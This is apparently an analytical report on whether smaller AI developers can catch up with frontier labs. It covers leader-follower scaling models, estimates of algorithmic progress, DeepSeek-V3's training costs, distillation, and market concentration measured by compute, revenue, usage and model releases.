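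METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues combined past growth in this horizon with updated annual growth rates for hardware (1.36 times), algorithms (2.8 times) and the leading developer's spending (3.0 times). They assumed that the leader and the follower both started at GPT-4's level. With those inputs, the gap between their success rates on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls below 3 points by 2033. By then, the leader's time horizon is about 14,000 hours and the follower's is 67, so their models perform almost equally on one-hour tasks but differ greatly in the length of task they can complete. The paper presents these results as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

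When a test score is near its maximum, small gains can also hide large proportional drops in the error rate. Suppose answering a question takes T tokens and the AI model must get each one right independently. If ℓ is the excess loss, accuracy is about e^(−ℓT), and when errors are rare the error rate is about ℓT. More compute can keep halving that rate indefinitely. Engineers count such progress in nines of reliability, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. These scores differ by less than one percentage point, but in a million tasks a model with 99% accuracy fails 10,000 times and one with 99.9% accuracy fails 1,000 times.

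Measured by the ratio of excess losses, the meek follower never catches up. In the 2025 equations its excess loss is nearly twice the leader's after 3.3 years, seven times after ten years and about fifty times after twenty, even though the absolute gap has almost vanished by then. Someone who drafts emails with AI can ignore this difference, but it matters to a company that runs millions of unsupervised tasks where each failure is expensive.

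In computer chess, a program's playing strength has no obvious upper limit, and better hardware and methods keep raising it, but its win rate against humans can't exceed 100%. Any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so for that purpose small budgets have caught up completely. Performance can also level off on a scale that has no limit in theory. In some board games, giving a program more computing time per move eventually stops raising its rating. Researchers therefore have to measure how performance responds to compute rather than infer it from the type of scale.

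Fogelson and colleagues expect some fields to become more concentrated and others less. The escalation of spending in Sutton's theory should stop if most customers are like the first engineer, but it can continue if enough are like the second. For this reason, Fogelson and colleagues want more research on how revenue grows with compute.

The classification does not cover contests in which only rank counts. If a government gives a contract to whichever AI model scores highest, a developer with a tiny lead can win every time, even on a test where developers' scores are converging.

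### Where the calculation could fail

The most important assumption in the meek models calculation is that a small developer gets the same improvements in methods as the leader. If the leader kept all of them to itself, the follower would gain only from cheaper chips, by a factor of 1.4 a year, compared with 14 for the leader. The gap would peak at 0.55 after 5.8 years, almost three times as high as in the original calculation, and would still be 0.30 after twenty years. Fogelson and colleagues are right that the gap eventually closes as long as the follower makes some steady progress, but in this case it would close too slowly to affect anyone's plans.

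The evidence so far supports a case between full sharing and full secrecy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 AI models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, slightly faster than the meek models calculation assumes. But among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others. Part of that advantage may come from distillation.

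Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to the amount of compute. Private methods have therefore mattered most for small, efficient models, which are the kind a developer on a small budget has to build. A newcomer with average methods would do worse than the equations suggest, and one with unusually good methods would do better. Fogelson and colleagues add that some improvements in methods help more at larger scales, which also favours the leaders.

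The scaling law also assumes that both developers learn from the same kind of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much data matters by training small models on every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data multiplied the effectiveness of compute by 12.0, and better methods multiplied it by 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, so the split may differ at the frontier. If it is similar there, a leader that keeps its best data private withholds most of the progress that the follower is assumed to share.

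Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the calculation. Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence by the limited number of abilities that can be learned from human text, and they are unsure whether this holds when AI models learn by practising. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Loss can therefore miss differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

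OpenAI's chief scientist still considers loss the best guide to progress. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that an AI model gains by learning to predict data. That may be true, but a developer that harnesses it better still has an advantage. Two developers with equal loss could have products with very different capabilities, and a follower would have to close that gap as well as the gap in loss.

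Recent data also cast doubt on the smooth progress in the meek models equations, where the leader's loss falls by a smaller amount each year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since then. If private discoveries caused this acceleration, the leaders are pulling away in a way the equations leave out.

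In *gw's Shortform* on the online forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power at once. If so, the acceleration is a one-off, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the trend. Figures from a single company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

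Finally, convergence is a long-run result, and the leader's spending can't grow at the assumed rate for that long. After twenty years, the original $1,000 would have grown 110 billion-fold to $110 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Today's leaders are closer to the limit, since training costs that started at $400 million and grew 3.57 times a year would pass $1 trillion in just over six years. Growth could slow well before that, because Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expect companies to cut back sharply if their investments fail to produce revenue.

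When Gundlach and colleagues stopped the growth in spending after five years, the gap in loss hardly changed, because the leader was already gaining little from each extra dollar. Slower spending growth matters more on measures with no upper limit, such as the ratio of rivals' error rates to the leader's. If the leader's spending stops growing faster than its rivals', the leader still makes fewer errors than they do, but that ratio stops rising.

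## What it costs to match a capability that already exists

How soon a small budget catches up with a large one depends heavily on how fast better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance. The meek models calculation assumes that this compute falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. That figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates range from a factor of about 2 to 60 a year, partly because they measure different things.

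### The eight-month halving

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 230 language models on standard sets of Wikipedia and newspaper text. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of text it trains on, D. They added the year of publication, Y, so that the same N and D count for more in a later year:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y0))

effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

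Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress estimated from the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so progress on either N or D saves compute. If better methods doubled the value of both each parameter and each piece of text every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Matching a model two years after its release therefore takes about 4% of the original compute at the fast end of that range and 30% at the slow end.

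The data cover only pretraining, so the estimate excludes what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues also assumed that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. They tried versions of their equations without that assumption, and some fitted the data almost as well.

### Estimates since then

*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open-weight models, adjusted for falling hardware prices, to estimate an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year. This is close to the older figure, but it measures the efficiency of running models, so it only indirectly supports a claim about training them.

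Patel and Han's experiments imply slower progress. Their gains of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from models multiply to about 44 over six years, or 1.9 times a year. They used only public methods and datasets, so a small developer could progress at roughly this rate without hiring from a leading company or copying its models. They doubt that the gains from data carry over fully to large models, which can learn from almost any text and so depend less on careful selection than small models with little capacity.

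At the other extreme, the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates progress in matching what someone else has already achieved. One commenter objected that the separate results behind the estimate ranged from 1.2 to more than 19,000, a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter also wanted one estimate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for GPT, Claude or Gemini. Separating them seems right, because a model that used a lot of compute for its level of performance is easy to match with less.

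There are also rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how the companies calculate these gains and gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the company reports a gain of about 3 times. But if it used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the resulting model might only match one trained with 2.5×10^25 FLOP using the old methods, a gain of 2.5 times. The smaller number is more useful to a follower trying to match the 2025 model, who would need about 4×10^24 FLOP with the new methods.

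These rates imply very different costs. If chip prices stayed the same, matching a $400 million training run two years later would cost about $110 million at 1.9 times a year, $51 million at 2.8, $4 million at 10 and $110,000 at 60. The $110,000 figure is hard to believe, because two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spend tens of millions of dollars a year on final runs.

### Gains that need a large budget

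The eight-month halving compounds to a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this saving to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9 because their effects overlap.

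They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grow with scale. Most did not, but the advantage of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew steadily with compute. At 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute used to train a notable model in 2023, they extrapolate that switching to transformers saves a factor of 352. The Chinchilla scaling law, which led developers to train on more text for each parameter, saves a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted saves 2.6. Together these save a factor of about 3,360, equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, better methods may have saved only a factor of 20 over the whole period, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give in ten years of better chips.

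Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation and is sensitive to how well they measured the LSTM's scaling. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern from a model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any scale together saved a factor of 3.5, compared with 10 to 50 for the transformer at large scale.

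Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. This is worse news for a university or start-up with a few thousand dollars of compute than for a serious follower. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly 250 times the compute at which the researchers estimate the 3,360-fold saving, so it was easily large enough to benefit. Followers could also use both of the big inventions, which were public.

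Finding the next such invention is harder for a follower. Josephson cites multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that looked unimportant when researchers tried it on small models in 2019 but became valuable in large ones. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson calls this a fair point, but adds that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s. A follower can skip those experiments if the leader publishes the result, but otherwise needs enough compute to rediscover it.

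### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of catching up cheaply. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that cost about $5.6 million. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, according to Josephson, about eleven times as many.

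Much of the saving comes from a design known as mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. It trained on about 22 tokens for each of its parameters, or roughly 15 trillion in all, so the formula 6 × N × D gives:

6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

If the model had used every parameter for every token, DeepSeek's training run would have needed 18 times as much compute. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic at lower numerical precision, which is faster.

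The $5.6 million covers only renting the chips for one successful run. It excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, researchers' salaries, and collecting and cleaning the data. It also excludes the price of buying the hardware. Completing 2.788 million chip-hours in two months takes about 1,900 chips, which would cost $58 million at $30,000 each.

Even so, people often quote the $5.6 million figure as the whole cost of a different model, DeepSeek-R1. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives R1 a "reported training cost of under $6 million" and puts this at about a thousandth of what the leaders had projected, based on a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of $5–10 billion per run by 2025–2026. But DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by training V3 further, and the $5.6 million doesn't include that step. Amodei was also forecasting the cost of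 the most capable future models, whereas R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had already built.

A fairer comparison is with GPT-4, whose final run cost $40 million on the amortised measure and perhaps twice that at cloud prices. V3 came out 21 months later. At the growth rates in the meek models calculation, which combine better methods and cheaper chips, the cost of matching GPT-4 should have fallen about elevenfold by then, to roughly $4 million to $7 million. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but by far less than a thousandfold.

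Grogan is on firmer ground in pointing out that DeepSeek published its methods. Other followers could then use them without paying for the experiments.

### The research around the final run

Companies rarely disclose what those experiments cost, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost for three companies. They used Epoch AI's earlier work on OpenAI and the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

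| Company | Research and development compute over a year | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate), and models the companies never released. Headline training costs may therefore greatly understate the cost of developing a model. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, a $5.6 million final run would imply roughly $25–58 million of research compute, before salaries. This estimate is rough because the shares cover all of a company's final runs in a year, not just one model's.

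On the other reading, if nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute went on finding out what works, a rival that already knows what works could in principle reproduce the result for a tenth of the money. It can learn from papers, rumours or the behaviour of released models. Even just knowing that a result is possible saves effort.

If followers skip most of the exploration, final runs should take up a larger share of their compute than of OpenAI's. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to test it. MiniMax's result also depends on Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo's training runs, the share falls to about 12%, although this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

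The share of compute spent on final runs is a poor test of how much a follower saves, because a follower that needs half as many experiments and a final run half as large spends half as much money with no change in the share. The totals may be more informative. Z.ai spent about a twenty-third of what OpenAI did and MiniMax about a thirty-fifth, and both had models good enough to sell. Neither was at the frontier, so this shows that a follower can stay in business on far less money than OpenAI spends, not that it can match OpenAI for $200 million. Both also spent over three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs, so developers evidently still have to work out how to implement a method they already know works.

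### Distillation

A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions or tasks, recording the responses, and training its own model to produce similar ones. If the responses include working code or the steps of a solution, the follower gets worked examples that it would otherwise have to buy from experts or produce through its own reinforcement learning.

The clearest case is MiniMax. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that the company extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer. The evidence about Z.ai is very weak. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but a model could learn to do this from AI-written text on the web.

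Distillation is attractive because it can cost far less than paying people to write answers. At an assumed 3 cents per exchange, 13 million exchanges would cost $390,000, less than 0.3% of MiniMax's $141 million of research compute. Paying people an assumed $10 per answer for the same number would cost $130 million. MiniMax could avoid that expense by generating examples with its own models or with open-weight ones, but the answers would probably be worse.

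Denain and Wu's figures allow another rough estimate of what restricting distillation would do. If distillation is the only reason MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, losing access to Claude would lower its share to OpenAI's 9.6%. The same final runs would then need about $330 million of research compute, 2.4 times what MiniMax spent. If the difference is due to the video models instead, the increase would be much smaller. Even the high figure is less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a well-funded follower could probably pay it. A restriction also wouldn't stop followers from learning through papers, rumours or staff who change employer.

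### Do the newest methods still spread?

All of this assumes that followers can find out what the leaders did. OpenAI's pretraining data from November 2026 raise the possibility that they no longer can. Cotra and Denain, of METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models since GPT-3.5 and found that loss on OpenAI's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

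Losses were roughly flat before the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. Followers can copy some of that progress by distillation, because the model's output includes both its reasoning and its answers. Better pretraining is probably harder to copy this way. If it is now the main source of progress again, followers may have to pay for more of the work themselves.

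The evidence for the break is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between older and newer models. Two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR tentatively attributes this difference to variation in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

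If the break is real, it could come from the backlog that gw blames rather than from secret methods. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described Spud, a model from about March 2026, in similar terms. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, which is enough time for one or more larger training runs. Part of the fall in loss would then come from spending, which is expensive for a follower to match but doesn't require a new discovery. OpenAI has published the models' losses but not their training compute, which is needed to separate the effect of spending from that of better methods.

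Older evidence doesn't settle the matter. Mertens and colleagues found that a large part of progress was shared across developers, but the models they studied came out by March 2025, almost a year before the break. The best open-weight models still trail the best public models by months rather than years, so any secrets have not held followers back for long. But that comparison covers only models the public can use, and OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, but one from a follower such as DeepSeek would be more useful. If it fell sharply a few months after OpenAI's, that would be good evidence that the methods had spread.

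## Market data: how concentrated frontier development is today

If followers can match the leaders within months and at a fraction of the cost, many developers should be at or near the frontier. Market data can test this, but the result depends on whether one measures computing power, customers, revenue or the number of models released, because a company that leads on one measure may trail on another.

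The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index puts these measures on a common scale. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, so 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. US competition authorities have treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated since 2023, when they lowered the threshold from 2,500. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected several of the values below in a study of AI's supply chain.

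| What is counted | Period | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by five American developers | December 2025 | 2,220 | 4.5 firms |
| Revenue from cloud services | 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 firms |
| Estimated market shares in language-model services | early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 firms |
| Use of models on the OpenRouter platform | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 firms |
| "Frontier" models released, by developer | 2025 | 490 | 20 firms |
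| "Frontier" models released, by country | 2025 | about 4,040 | 2.5 countries |
| "Frontier" models released, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 countries |

### Computing power in use

Computing power is the measure most closely tied to the cost of reaching the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much five American developers had available for research, training and serving customers. It gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the top speed of a mixed fleet of chips.

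| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |

For the 2025 totals, the index works out as:

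28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220

Five equal firms would score 2,000, the lowest value possible for a group of five, so the result means that these five are fairly similar in size. Epoch AI chose which developers to include, so the result doesn't show that only five matter. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that leading Chinese developers belong in the data in principle, but the researchers started with the American industry because they know it better.

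Adding the Chinese developers would probably not change the index much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is about 1 million H100-equivalents, less than Anthropic alone was using. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

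The five developers' combined computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, from 1.5 million to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, while the index barely moved from its 2024 value of about 2,190. Anthropic's share rose from 14% to 19% and xAI's fell from 14% to 10%, but all five stayed in contention even though keeping up became much more expensive. The index covers only these five, so it cannot show whether smaller developers gave up.

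Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives almost the same result for 2025. The figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo to investors from OpenAI, which had a motive to make its rival look small. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess what share of the parent company's chips the AI lab uses, and assumed roughly half in each case. If DeepMind's figure is at the top of its interval, DeepMind was well ahead of OpenAI and the index was about 2,450. If it is at the bottom, the index stays near 2,220. The developers' ranking is therefore less certain than the level of concentration.

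The totals also include chips used to answer customers' queries. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between customers and research in 2025, which leaves about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. Epoch AI thinks that DeepMind used roughly 1 million for the same purpose. Anthropic put about 60% of its 2025 compute spending into training and research, and the same share of its fleet would be about 700,000. Based on these rough numbers, at least three developers seem to have had research fleets of similar size.

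Even OpenAI uses only a modest share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers' 6.1 million is 38% of that. The total assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. If installation takes six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. The remaining compute probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, robotics, biology, and the systems that choose ads and posts on social media.

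With 16 million as the total, the five developers contribute only about 325 points to the index. This lower figure suggests that a newcomer with enough money could try to outbid other users for chips, while the 2,220 figure measures concentration among the developers it would then have to compete with. The lower figure may rise, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

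### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use, and the owners and users are mostly different companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total. If the other four had equal shares, the five would contribute about 1,150 points to an ownership index, and a less even split would raise that figure.

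OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The two accounted for nearly half of the computing power that the five developers used at the end of 2025. Renting has allowed companies without large data centres of their own to compete at the frontier, even though ownership of chips is concentrated.

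Owning many chips is not enough to put a company at the frontier. Amazon and Microsoft both have large fleets and their own AI labs, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes those labs as much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. Google may have rented out too many of its chips. 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, covers an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis of Google's agreement to supply its rival Anthropic with up to a million of Google's own chips. SemiAnalysis argues that Google kept no right to take the chips back and so left itself short of computing power for training.

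Such rentals can change the distribution of computing power within months. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, xAI's parent company, $1.25 billion a month for all of one data centre and part of another. The fully rented data centre holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what xAI had been using five months earlier. Google agreed to rent about the same amount from SpaceX from October, for $920 million a month. SpaceX is expanding quickly enough that its own lab still had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. The estimates for December 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power each developer has now.

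Akimitsu's cloud index of 1,410 is a weaker guide to who controls AI chips. It uses shares of cloud revenue, of which the three largest providers hold 63%, as a proxy for installed computing capacity. It also leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use, such as Meta's, since Meta has no cloud business. Akimitsu's main finding is that a few firms or a single country dominate chipmaking equipment, packaging and some minerals further up the supply chain.

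### Usage and revenue

The market looks far less concentrated when measured by usage. Akimitsu used market share data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers query many companies' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest supplier had 19% of usage, no other reached 16%, and the concentration index was 1,149. The true value is slightly higher because the calculation counts the smallest suppliers' shares as zero.

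OpenRouter is probably an unusual platform because its customers can choose among many suppliers in one place, so they may switch more readily than other buyers. The data exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and direct purchases from Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models account for about 66% of activity, and the best of them are months behind the frontier. A company can therefore gain a large share of usage without developing a frontier model, so Akimitsu's label "frontier-model usage" is too generous.

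Measuring market share by usage also gives cheap models more weight than measuring it by revenue. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that Alibaba's models cost an average of $0.24 per million tokens in March 2026, while Anthropic's cost more than $3. At those prices, Alibaba would need more than twelve times Anthropic's usage to earn the same revenue.

The same study's index fell 54%, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 by early 2026, passing 3,215 by early 2024 and 2,290 by early 2025. OpenAI's declining share accounts for the whole fall. It dropped from 65% of the market, which contributed 4,225 points, to 34%, which contributed 1,156. The other firms' contribution rose from about 330 points to 930 as some of them became large. DeepSeek's share grew from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The market has moved away from one dominant firm, but the four largest still hold 81%, down from about 95%.

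*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* classifies the latest value as moderately concentrated and concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is therefore less urgent. That classification uses the old threshold of 2,500. Under the 2023 guidelines, every value in the series counts as highly concentrated. More than half of the fall came in the first year, and the index dropped only about 200 points in the last. The study had no data on how much customers bought and estimated market shares indirectly, so a change that small could easily be noise.

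Revenue would be a better measure of who can afford the next model. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, while Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Full figures for their rivals are missing, but it is possible to work out how much the rivals would have to earn to bring the index below 1,800. If T is the whole market's revenue in billions of dollars, and every other developer is tiny, then:

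index = 10,000 × (65² + 40²) ÷ T²

The index reaches 1,800 when T is about 180. For that, the other developers would need combined revenue of about $75 billion a year, or more if some of them are large. Because $75 billion is nearly twice OpenAI's revenue, the market was probably highly concentrated by this measure.

Differences in accounting weaken the result slightly. Anthropic counts the full price of Claude when a cloud partner sells it, whereas OpenAI, until 2026, counted only its 20% share of such sales. OpenAI estimated early in the year that Anthropic's revenue would be about a quarter lower under OpenAI's rules. With that correction, the other developers would need about $60 billion.

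Although revenue is concentrated, the leader has changed. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $1 billion at the start of 2025 and overtook OpenAI's within about 18 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the latest figure from the company's own filing. In the newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026) compares the two companies and estimates OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion in late November. That would mean OpenAI's revenue had grown by as much as three-quarters in three months, so the estimate needs better evidence.

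### Companies and countries

The lowest and highest values in the first table come from the same list of models, which Akimitsu took from Epoch AI's records and sorted by developer and then by country. The index by developer is about 490 for 2025, while the index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. Akimitsu concludes that the field is competitive among firms but concentrated in the United States and China.

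The list uses the word "frontier" very loosely. It contains 121 frontier models from 2023, 168 from 2024 and 164 from 2025, which is one every 2.2 days in 2025. Only a handful can have been at the highest level of capability when they were released. An index of 490 corresponds to 20 developers with equal shares, which is a plausible number of organisations releasing notable models but not of organisations competing to build the best one. The list also gives every model the same weight, so a company that releases ten small models counts for more than a company that releases a single record-breaking model.

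The rise to 5,539 is also fragile because it is based on only 23 models, from the first seven months of 2026. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives exactly that value. With that split, moving two models from the leading country to the second would lower the index to 4,934. Akimitsu treats the figure as provisional. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,040. That is well above the 2023 value, so the two countries' dominance has grown, though by less than the 2026 figure suggests.

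A developer's nationality is not always obvious either. An Epoch AI table of top-scoring models lists Google DeepMind as British, although its parent company is American. If Akimitsu's data follow the same rule, some of the 17 models that came from neither China nor the United States in 2025 belong to Google.

China's share depends heavily on the measure. Its companies owned about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, released 48% of the models on Akimitsu's list that year and supplied about 66% of the usage on OpenRouter in July 2026. Chinese developers therefore play a much larger part in supplying capable models than in spending at the frontier.

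### Who has had the best public model

Counting the companies that have actually held the lead avoids the problem of deciding which models belong on a list. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score for each model. These are some of the models that have held the highest score:

| Took the lead | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic |
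| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google |
| Before June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |

GPT-4 led for about a year, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for nearly as long. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, with a median lead of about seven weeks. This count exaggerates the rivalry between companies because some models replaced another from the same developer, as when o1 replaced o1-mini. All ten models in the table come from three companies.

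The leads have often been small. ProPakistani reports that Claude Fable 5 took first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point equals less than four weeks of progress. That gap is also well within the margin of error, since the 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro spans about seven points. Artificial Analysis, which uses different tests and a different scale, gave Fable 5 a clearer lead of nearly five points over any other developer's best model. By mid-June, however, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 as unavailable.

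By September 2026 the order on that index was Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The ranking bears little relation to computing power. Google DeepMind probably had the second-largest computing fleet at the end of 2025 but ranked seventh. Z.ai ranked sixth, though it had recently spent about a twenty-third as much as OpenAI on research compute. Timing explains part of the mismatch, because a developer's rank can jump with its next release. In July, Google's best model on the index was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its line of smaller, faster models.

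Several commentators now describe frontier AI as a contest between two companies, but they disagree about which two. In July, SemiAnalysis called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, ranked Google fifth and thought Meta might pass Google within six months. Parekh chose the same pair in November and gave their best models equal scores. In December, Pejic (2026) chose Anthropic and Google in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, after Anthropic's IPO and with OpenAI under financial pressure. The leading group is probably larger than two, since the second company named changed within a week or two.

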